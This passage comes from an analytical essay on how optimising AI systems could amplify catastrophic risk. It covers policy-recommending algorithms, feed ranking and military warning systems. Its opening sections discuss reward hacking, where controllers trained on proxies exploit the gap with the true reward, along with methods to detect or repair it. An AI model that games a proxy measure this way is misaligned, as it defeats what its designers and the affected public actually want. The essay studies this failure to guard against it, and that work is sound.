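The proxy and true rewards usually rose and fell together, even for controllers that had learned to exploit the gap between them. Only one proxy, average speed at the merge, was negatively correlated with the true reward. A ministry that tested its measure against past data and found a strong correlation would therefore have learned little about what happens when a powerful algorithm optimises that measure.

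Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad controllers without using the true reward. Their detectors compared an unknown controller's choices with those of a trusted controller of moderate quality in the same situations, and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random bad controller as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 88.1% and another 45.2%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The test used only 10 to 23 controllers per task, and one of the researchers labelled them as bad or acceptable. The method is also limited because a much better controller would look unusual too.

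### Later attempts to repair or restrain the proxy

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so we can't conclude much from the exact sizes at which their behaviour changed. Researchers still use the simulators to test remedies, with mixed results.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to it. The method simulates one history with a controller trained on the proxy and another with a reference controller. An evaluator picks the better history, and the resulting correction mainly lowers the score of whatever the proxy had overvalued. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons. But the evaluator in these tests was a statistical model of human preferences.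 A real official who failed to notice what was wrong with a history could not supply the correction.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term for a controller that does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. This is a better test for amplification than comparing large networks with small ones, because it shows whether people end up worse off than under existing practice. A traffic controller that uses average speed as its proxy still counts as a failure under this definition.

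A base policy also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the search for straying from it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out how much protection closeness can give. In simplified notation, their result is:

true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, P is the gain in the proxy, and D measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base. Gains in both rewards are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and P is 1. If D is 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.2. If D is 5, the bound falls to −0.4, so the new policy could be worse than the base. Liu, Sun and Zheng train controllers against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation, and report better worst-case results than the earlier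 penalty method across five environments.

The correlation r is the weak point here because it covers only situations that arise under the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad in situations the base policy never reaches without affecting r. A government would also have to estimate r from data, and it could not learn from quiet years how well a measure tracks welfare during a catastrophe.

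Staying close to a safe policy can also block improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments laid out on a grid. It looked for a penalty strength that would rank a controller trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and a controller that exploited the proxy. In many cases no such strength existed, because a penalty heavy enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

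### A disaster that the record leaves out

A policy-recommending algorithm can also do harm without exploiting anything strange. The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented.

A country spends 2% of its annual output on reserves, such as stored food and spare hospital capacity. Each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs five years' output without the reserves and one year's output with them.

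| | Annual cost of reserves | Expected annual loss from disaster | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reserves | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Without reserves | 0% | 5% | 5% |

The reserves are worth having. But suppose an algorithm scores policies on the past ten years. There is a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance that those years contain no disaster. In that case the reserves cost 2% every year and had no benefit, so the algorithm recommends cutting them. Cutting them leaves the hazard unchanged but increases vulnerability, because a disaster is just as likely as before and does five times the damage.

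Even a much longer record might be too short to show whether reserves are worthwhile. Each disaster costs four years' output more without reserves than with them, so reserves pay for themselves if the annual chance of disaster is above 0.5%. The algorithm therefore has to distinguish an annual chance of 1% from one below 0.5%. At 1%, a century of data would have a 37% chance of containing no disaster, and it would take about 300 years of data to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A short record can also make disasters look too common. About 9% of ten-year records would contain exactly one disaster, which would suggest an annual chance of 10% and might lead the algorithm to buy far too much protection.

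Pooling data from many countries is a better solution. If fifty countries faced independent disasters, the chance that none of them had one in ten years would be under 1%. Pooling works for floods and earthquakes, but not for disasters that strike every country at once, which include most of the hazards that could end civilisation.

Designers can add the disaster to the simulator, which is a real advantage of simulators over records, but somebody must then estimate its probability and the harm it would do. For an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war there is no reliable frequency to look up, and in this example the recommendation depends on whether the estimated probability is above or below 0.5%. The recommendation would therefore rest on expert judgement, much as it does without the algorithm. Sensible modelling practice also tends to exclude events that have not happened yet. Trott and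 colleagues, for example, explain that the availability of data or existing knowledge informed all their modelling choices.

A country that loses five years' output can still rebuild. The cut in reserves adds to existential risk only if the extra damage makes permanent collapse more likely.

### Horizons, simulators and spoiled data

Designers must decide how far ahead a system plans. Zheng and colleagues' simulation stops after ten tax years, so nothing later has any value. Their training also applied a discount factor of 0.998 at each of the hundred steps in a year, which makes a gain at the end of the ten years count for about 14% of the same gain at the start. These settings are harmless in a toy economy, but in a system that advised on sea walls or nuclear waste, similar settings would be a major political decision that might look like a technical one. A loss a century away counts for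 less than 1% of the same loss today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and for 37% at a rate of 1%. Governments already make this choice when they appraise projects, so the danger is mainly that the choice becomes harder to see.

The simulator can be wrong as well. When Trott and colleagues ran theirs forward into 2021 under the real policies, it accounted for 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% of the variance in deaths. They then varied how strongly restrictions affected jobs and infections. The learned policies beat the real ones under most of these changes, but not under some of the larger ones. These results are reassuring about wrong numbers in the equations, but they can't show the effect of leaving something out of the simulator, such as a second variant.

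Policies also change the data used to judge them. The Lucas critique in economics is that past data do not show how people will respond to a new policy. Zheng and colleagues partly answer it by simulating people who adapt, although real people are less consistently rational than the simulated ones. A worse problem arises when a policy damages the measurement itself. For example, a health ministry's software might score policies by reported infections, so that cutting tests would improve the score. The policy would appear successful at the next review, and engineers who refitted the simulator to the new figures would make the disease look milder than it is. Each round would strengthen the case for less testing.

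### When officials defer to the output

Someone reviews these recommendations before they become policy and might catch a mistake, depending on what they can check. The tax schedules learned in Zheng and colleagues' simulation set their highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and their lowest rates on the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulation is too complex to allow an intuitive explanation of such schedules, and they treat the differences between scenarios as evidence that the system adapts well. That is reasonable in a simulation, because the researchers can rerun the economy and look at the score. An official who receives an equally odd recommendation for a real country can't easily tell whether the algorithm has discovered a better policy or exploited an error.

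Officials may also come to trust a system too soon. If early gains come from slack, as in the theory of omitted attributes, officials will see the system at its best while they are deciding how closely to supervise it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one recommendation in twenty has a serious flaw and officials catch 80% of those. Then 1% of all recommendations are flawed and get through. If a run of successes makes officials less careful and they catch only 40%, the share that gets through rises to 3%, even though the software is no worse.

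Officials sometimes defer to an algorithm because its advice suits them. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and then hide behind its results. Similarly, an official who already wants to cut reserves could use a favourable recommendation to justify doing so. None of these experiments showed the output to human decision-makers, so they can't be used to estimate how often real officials would accept bad advice.

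### What governments use

AI tools that draft or summarise text do not search for the highest-scoring policy, so the failures described above do not apply to them directly. In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. One sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and another takes meeting notes. Such tools can still lose a minority view or misreport a fact, and a minister may decide badly as a result.

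People can easily go from using a general-purpose language model to summarise evidence to using it to rank policies. An adviser who asks it which tax plan would raise growth most has set up a policy-recommending algorithm, with growth as the proxy and no simulator that anyone can inspect.

Full optimisation of public policy was rare when the main experiments took place. Trott and colleagues wrote in 2021 that real-world policymaking had not widely adopted machine learning, and neither AI Economist paper reports that a government followed its recommendations. The hospital software is a better guide to documented harm, but it only allocated places within an existing programme. The argument that policy-recommending algorithms amplify existential risk is therefore mostly a forecast about how governments might use them.

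### Human advisers use crude measures too

Governments pursued growth figures, waiting times and crime statistics long before they had software to recommend policies, and voters judge them on numbers just as crude. Expert formulas can also leave out important effects. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. But in Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone from the others when taxes on high incomes rise. A typical statistical estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes was about 0.87, while the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Replacing such a formula with a learned system may well improve the advice.

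Politicians also ignore a great deal of advice, including most of what economists tell them about raising output. A minister who disregards the treasury's model seems unlikely to adopt a disastrous policy because software recommended it. This is a strong reason to expect the effect to be small for now, and the experiments don't address it.

Automation does widen the range of options. A committee compares a handful of tax plans, while Zheng and colleagues' system could choose from 1.8 billion each year. An adviser who wanted faster traffic would be unlikely to propose leaving drivers stranded on a ramp, and drivers would soon complain to any minister who tried it. Such complaints limit how far a government can push a bad proxy, whether a person or a program chose it.

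Cutting reserves meets less resistance because the savings are immediate and the people who will one day need the reserves don't know who they are. The software recommends the cuts and electoral incentives reward them, so political inertia offers little protection. Governments can also neglect reserves without an algorithm, so only the additional neglect it causes counts as amplification.

Automation also makes some checks easier. A government can search with a quick measure and then judge the result with a more thorough one, such as an independent review, that the search had no opportunity to exploit. In the reserves example, a stress test would help but a year-long pilot would not, because that year would probably be quiet too. The objective is a written formula, so a reviewer can see that it omits disasters, then simulate a disaster under both options and compare the losses. These checks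 are harder to do on a minister's unwritten priorities.

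## Do content-ranking systems weaken the response to pandemics and climate change?

A content-ranking system, which orders posts, videos or search results by predicted user behaviour, reaches the public every time someone opens an app, whereas a policy-recommending algorithm affects the public only when an official acts on its advice. Content ranking can't create a virus and emits little carbon, so it could amplify these risks only by making society more vulnerable to them. People who rely on the feed might become less willing to get vaccinated, or to share the cost of climate policy with neighbours they have learned to dislike. Content ranking is the one clear case of proxy failure in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph.

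### How a feed puts posts in order

For each post that a person might see, a model estimates the probability of several reactions, such as a click, a like, a reply or two minutes of viewing. The system multiplies each probability p by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and shows the highest totals first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in 2023. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the accompanying notes weighted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for a second post the chances are 2% and 3%. Counting only likes and replies, the first post scores 0.32 and the second scores 0.82. The second therefore appears higher, although the reader is one-fifth as likely to like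 it. People reply to posts that infuriate them as well as to posts they enjoy, and both kinds of reply count equally.

The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that X released a newer version of its code in January 2026. xAI's documentation describes a model, based on the company's language model Grok, that predicts the reactions. The score is still a weighted combination of them.

The best-documented set of weights is Facebook's from 2018. People had been commenting, liking and resharing less, so the company built a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report on leaked internal documents, gives the points for the first half of that year:

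| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A long comment from a stranger therefore earned nine points, the same as nine likes at full weight, whether or not it was kind.

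To find out what people valued, Facebook's staff spent a little over a month surveying more than 69,000 users in five countries and studying experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments. But they asked about kinds of interaction, and a researcher interviewed by Metz pointed out that the document did not mention asking about the content of posts. The survey also found that many users put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with nothing added still counted as much as five likes.

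Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between engagement and stated preference. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order without knowing which list each came from. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so on politics it was increasing engagement, its proxy, while giving users less of what they said they wanted.

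### The steps from a feed to a hazard

Several steps, set out below, lie between a ranking system's poor choice of political posts and a worse pandemic. The argument depends on all of them, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking changes what people see | Strong |
| What people see changes their beliefs and trust | Mixed, with small effects in some trials and none in others |
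| Beliefs change behaviour, such as vaccination or support for climate policy | Moderate for vaccine-sceptical posts; no feed trial described here isolates climate policy |
| Behaviour changes the damage | Strong for vaccination, more indirect for climate policy |
| The extra damage becomes permanent | Unmeasured |

Polarisation could matter at the second and third steps because responding to either hazard requires cooperation. Vaccinated people can protect strangers as well as themselves, and a country that cuts its emissions pays for it while the whole world benefits. People are more willing to contribute if they expect others to do their part. Affective polarisation, or hostility between supporters of opposing parties, weakens that expectation. It can also make policies short-lived. If each new government reverses what its rivals did, a company has little reason to build a low-carbon power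 plant that needs forty years to pay for itself.

Hostility between parties doesn't always prevent a response, though. People who despise each other's parties can still all get vaccinated, provided that neither party has made the vaccine a test of loyalty. A trial showing that content ranking changes how people feel about the other party therefore doesn't by itself show that ranking weakens the response to a pandemic.

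### What ranking changes on the screen

In Milli and colleagues' audit, the posts that the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. If anger followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological posts. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Both lists reflected the same choices about whom to follow, so those choices can't explain the difference.

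Outsiders can't see or control a platform's algorithm, so for a later experiment William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, a network that lets outside developers do this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to different feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based one raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

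Ranking also changes whose posts people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts in people's algorithmic and chronological feeds on X in 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Official accounts appeared about equally often in both. During an epidemic, an algorithmic feed like this might show the health ministry's announcements about as often as a chronological feed would, but leave out much of the reporting that explained them.

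But turning off the ranking algorithm can make feeds worse in some ways. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give some users chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, reports that these users saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, the amount of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. A chronological feed might therefore have exposed people to more bad health information than the ranked one did. It is well established that ranking changes what people see, which is the first step in the chain, but the direction of the change depends on the platform and the kind of content.

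### Whether it changes minds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change than switching the whole algorithm on or off. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. If a post showed at least four of these, the extension could move it within the feed.

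The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the following week, it moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and showed other participants more of them that agreed with their own politics. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The table compares the results with those of the other studies.

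| Study | Change to the feed | Participants and length | Effect on feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram algorithms off | Three months in 2020 | No detectable change |
| Milli and colleagues | None; users rated individual posts | 806 users, one survey at a time, 2023 | Felt worse about opponents after the algorithm's posts, by 0.17 standard deviations |
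| Gauthier and colleagues | X algorithm on or off | 4,965 users, seven weeks, 2023 | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 727 users, one week, 2024 | 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 529 users, one week, 2024 | 2.48 degrees colder |
| Northwestern University | Engagement ranking in place of a chronological feed | 2,000 users across all feeds, eight weeks, 2024 | Saw their network as more hostile to the other side |

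Piccardi and colleagues compare their shifts of about two degrees on a hundred-point scale to about three years of the long-term change in American party hostility, which makes the shifts sound large. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The extension had also removed about 91% of people's exposure to these posts, which leaves little room for a larger effect from the same change over a week. It is unknown whether the effect would grow or fade over a year. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but were not detectable in the survey afterwards.

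Gauthier and colleagues did find that the algorithm affected opinions about current issues. Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Users who switched the algorithm off did not shift in the opposite direction.

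These trials were designed to study political division, and their outcomes are poor measures of how content ranking might weaken the response to a pandemic or climate change. Someone can feel colder towards the other party and still trust the family doctor. For pandemics, a trial would ideally measure trust in health authorities and then check vaccination records.

### Why the trials disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different changes. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched X's algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had, so the algorithm's earlier influence remained in their chronological feeds. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they switched Meta's algorithms off. They also acknowledge that people who had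 chosen a chronological feed may differ in personality from the rest, which could account for some of the asymmetry.

The outcomes differ too. Party loyalty forms over many years and rarely changes in seven weeks, but a few persuasive posts may change someone's opinion about a recent criminal investigation. A study that measures only party loyalty could miss a real effect on opinions about current events. Trust in a new vaccine is probably more like those opinions than like party loyalty, at least when the vaccine first appears.

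A more serious limitation is that every trial changes only a few people's feeds. Publishers and politicians keep writing for the old algorithm, so the control and treatment groups read from the same supply of posts. Metz reports an internal Facebook note from April 2019 which said that the 2018 formula had pushed European political parties to publish far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of the party's posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

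Suppose followers of that party would see 85% negative posts in a ranked feed and 80% in a chronological one. A trial comparing the two feeds would find a difference of five percentage points. But if the party's estimate and explanation were right, ranking would have raised the negative share by 35 points, from the original 50% to 85%. The trial would have missed 30 of those points because that part of the increase reached both groups.

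The note is weak evidence for the size of this effect. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negative campaigning, and European politics also changed in other ways during those years. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the new formula was not a "sea change" because the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. Still, the parties' account is a specific reason to think user-level trials could understate the total effect. An experiment that changed the ranking for a whole country would measure it better, if a platform agreed to run one.

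### Vaccine posts that were not false

The evidence closest to a real hazard comes from Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), who studied Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025), a talk about this work, outlines the method. The researchers first ran experiments with 18,725 people in total to measure how vaccine content changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then combined these results with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 web links on about 233 million American Facebook users.

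Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did relatively little damage because few people saw them. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines had 46 times the total impact. MIT Sloan (2024) notes that the unflagged links were less persuasive per view but reached many more people. Much of this material came from mainstream news outlets, and ScienceAlert reports that stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook. Such a story can be accurate and still leave readers with a badly exaggerated idea of the danger, especially if they never see how many people received the vaccine safely.

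This fits the idea of proxy failure well. Ranking posts by clicks and comments gives a dull statistic no advantage over an alarming case, and removing false posts would leave the alarming case in place. But the study estimates the effect of the content, regardless of how people came to see it. Newspapers wrote these stories, and friends shared them. Without a comparison between ranking methods, we can't tell how many of the views a better objective would have prevented.

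An exploratory analysis by the same researchers suggested that up to 3 million more Americans, equal to about 1.3% of the users in the study, might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical material. A simple epidemic model gives a rough idea of the effect such a loss could have. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and the vaccine blocks infection completely. If half the population is vaccinated before the outbreak, about 29.1% of people eventually catch the disease. If coverage is 1.3 percentage points lower, about 31.1% do, which is 7% more infections.

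The increase is larger than the loss in coverage because each vaccination also protects other people. The COVID-19 vaccines only partly blocked infection, so this calculation does not estimate what happened in 2021. It also uses the researchers' upper figure and attributes the whole loss to the feed, whereas ranking alone would account for less of it, perhaps much less.

### Climate change has more steps

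None of the feed experiments above measured support for climate policy as its main outcome. After switching to X's algorithm, participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. If those issues displaced climate change as a priority, a feed could weaken the response without changing anyone's beliefs about the science, but the study's main results do not isolate that effect.

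A feed's effect on the climate response is also less direct than its effect on the pandemic response. A person can get vaccinated in an afternoon, but emissions fall mainly through laws and investment, so a feed would have to influence elections or party programmes first. The European parties said that engagement with positive posts and policy posts had dropped dramatically after 2018. A party that wants to introduce a carbon tax has to explain where the money goes, and the formula rewarded that less than attacking its opponents.

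If polarisation delayed every country's emissions cuts by five years, it would add about 0.09°C of warming. This assumes that emissions stay at roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and uses a central estimate of about 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes. The added warming would do real harm, but the scenario is generous about the influence of content-ranking systems, since it includes countries where people use different platforms or have little say in policy.

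Climate change is slow, so people have more time than in a pandemic to repair a bad ranking formula before the worst damage occurs. But if the formula has already delayed emissions cuts, much of the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

### The case that feeds matter little

Sceptics can point out that hostility between American parties was already growing in the 1980s and 1990s, before Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016. Partisan television and radio could explain part of the rise, as could voters' gradual sorting into parties that matched their religion and ideology. People also choose much of what they read. Milli and colleagues note that many of the YouTube users who watched extreme channels had subscribed to them or arrived through links from other sites.

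The Meta collaboration gave this view its strongest experimental support. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that algorithms had a tremendous effect on what people saw, but that changing them did not alter political attitudes. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Andrew Guess, likewise suggests that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation, even though some conservative Facebook users live in a bubble.

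Behaviour is even harder to shift. In Brady's experiment, the engagement-based feed changed how hostile people thought their network was, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. If eight weeks of a more hostile feed during a presidential election did not significantly change how people used the site itself, such a feed seems less likely to have a large effect on whether they accept a vaccine.

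The argument from timing shows only that ranking did not start the trend. Piccardi and colleagues' results suggest that ranking can still add to it, which is all that amplification requires. The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Every average effect measured so far is small. The main reason to expect a larger total is that publishers and politicians respond to ranking, and the evidence for that is mostly what they have said about themselves. Ranking probably makes cooperation somewhat harder in some countries, but the effect could easily be too small to notice beside the older causes.

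### From a worse response to a permanent loss

COVID-19 killed millions of people but did not come close to ending civilisation. A few per cent more infections would not have changed that. No experiment has measured whether content ranking could make a much worse event harder to recover from.

The existing results may not carry over to such an event. If a disease killed a third of those it infected, people might stay at home and queue for vaccines whatever they had read about rare side effects. The harm from ranking would then be greatest in moderate disasters. But the harm could also grow with the danger, because measures against a new disease work best early, when most people don't yet know anyone who has died of it and judge the danger largely from news and social media. A delay that would lead to thousands of deaths in an ordinary epidemic might lead to far more if the pathogen were deadly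 and spread quickly.

Even then, nobody knows how close the extra deaths would bring society to a point from which it could not recover. The same uncertainty applies to climate change. An extra tenth of a degree of warming could matter a great deal if it crossed an unknown threshold, but would otherwise make a bad outcome slightly worse.

### Changes to ranking that reduced the harm

Platforms can avoid some of this harm with little loss of user activity. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company had already tried halving the scores of bad posts, but a few scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. Changing the weights given to reactions worked better. According to Metz, Facebook lowered the angry reaction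 from five points to 1.5, and then planned to make it worth nothing from about October 2020. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising *Washington Post* reporting on the leaked documents, says that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were no less active on the site.

Outside researchers have since obtained similar results with their own designs. Brady's team tested a third feed on Bluesky that gave less prominence to people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. It reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant drop in time spent, likes or reshares when they moved hostile posts down, although they say a larger study might detect a small one.

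Asking people what they want to see corrects the proxy more directly, but it has a drawback. Milli and colleagues reranked each participant's posts by whether the participant had said they wanted more like them. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the less hostile ones, the list contained far fewer hostile posts and did not show readers more from their own side. They had only about twenty posts per person to rerank, and a platform could choose from many more.

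## Could military decision-support systems make nuclear war more likely?

Feeds and policy tools mostly affect how well a society copes with a disaster. Military software could also make the disaster itself more likely, because a nuclear war begins when somebody decides to use a weapon. Only a few people make that decision, possibly within minutes, relying on information that machines have collected and sorted.

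### Where software enters a nuclear crisis

Early-warning software searches satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. Intelligence analysts use other programs to search images and intercepted messages for clues to an opponent's plans. Targeting software matches weapons to sites, planning tools draw up and compare responses, and command systems carry the leader's orders to the forces. An error at an early stage can affect every later one. If an image classifier mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers, analysts may report that an attack is coming, and planners may then prepare only responses to an attack.

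Interest in AI is strongest at the earlier stages. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI could automate data collection and speed up sharing with allies. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon used AI to support analysis and planning in Iran. Such uses still matter for nuclear risk because a war between nuclear powers might well begin with conventional fighting, and the tools that staff already used would then shape how they understood the conflict.

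The Soviet Union automated part of the command stage during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", built to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. They asked over 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When an automated system controlled the strike, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support backing down. A government might therefore automate to make its threats more believable. That would be dangerous, but it would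 not be a proxy failure, because the system would be doing what its owners wanted.

### Wrong objectives, wrong classifications and over-reliance

People who worry about military AI often treat three kinds of failure as one. The first is a wrong objective. A planning tool that scored options by the number of enemy launchers destroyed in the first hour would rank a surprise attack highly, because the score leaves out retaliation from the surviving launchers.

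A system can misclassify what it detects even when its objective is sound, as when a sensor system identifies a rocket carrying a weather satellite as a missile. Over-reliance is a human failure, in which an officer accepts an output without enough scrutiny, much as civilian officials may defer to a policy algorithm.

A wrong objective is a proxy failure, whereas a bad sensor and a tired officer's lack of scepticism are not. Each problem needs a different fix, and the three can compound. An objective that heavily penalises missed attacks makes a system classify more harmless events as attacks, and an officer who trusts the system too much reports those false alarms to superiors.

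### How a warning system trades one error for another

The figures in this example are invented. A warning system examines 10,000 events a year, such as rocket tests, fires and odd reflections. One event in a million is an attack, or one attack a century. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other events.

Almost every alarm is false, even though the system sounds excellent. A million events would include one attack, which the system would probably detect, and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm is right about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose engineers retune the system to miss fewer attacks, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1%.

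| | Original setting | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| False alarms a year | About 10 | About 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | About 0.1% | About 0.01% |
| Average time between missed attacks | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

Whether the second setting is better depends on how the designers weigh the two errors. They could write the objective as a cost to minimise:

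cost = w × missed attacks + false alarms

Here w is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack. Retuning adds 90 false alarms and avoids 0.000009 missed attacks a year, so it lowers the weighted total of errors only if w is above 10 million.

The right value of w depends on a country's forces and circumstances, so measuring the sensors can't determine it. A missed attack is more dangerous for a country that keeps its missiles in known silos than for one with submarines at sea, which could still retaliate afterwards. A false alarm may waste only a few minutes of an officer's time in a quiet month, but it could prompt a launch in the middle of a war. A value of w that suited peacetime could therefore be badly wrong in a crisis, when the system matters most.

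A warning system could be optimised for a flawed proxy because some of its failures are easier to measure than others. Engineers can simulate many attacks and count how many the system misses, but they cannot easily simulate how a frightened government would respond to a false alarm. If they score the system mainly on missed attacks, its score could improve even as more false alarms make it more dangerous. A system scored only on missed attacks could get a perfect score by raising an alarm at every event.

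Over-reliance on the system multiplies the risk. If officers wrongly endorse one false alarm in 10,000, they will mistakenly report an attack about once in 1,000 years with the original setting and about once a century with the retuned one. If they grow more trusting and endorse one in 1,000, they will do so about once a decade with the retuned setting. Other people would still have to act on a mistaken report before a launch.

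### What a Soviet officer added in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

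Petrov had reasons for his judgement that were not part of the alarm. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar did not confirm the launches.

In the earlier example, one alarm at the original setting means about a 0.1% chance of an attack. If a separate radar with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 50%. If that radar had a clear view and stayed silent, the chance would fall back to one in a million. These figures assume that the two systems make mistakes independently. A second program trained on the same data might repeat the first one's error, so its agreement would add little evidence of an attack.

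The system made a wrong classification, but the error did not spread because Petrov, the officer on duty, did not over-rely on the machine. The incident is not clear evidence that the system had the wrong objective, nor does it prove that Petrov alone prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. His reasoning that five missiles were too few to be a real attack would also have led him to misread a genuine limited strike. Human judgement was valuable here because Petrov had information that the software lacked, but an officer who sees only a program's summary may not have such information.

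### Language models in simulated crises

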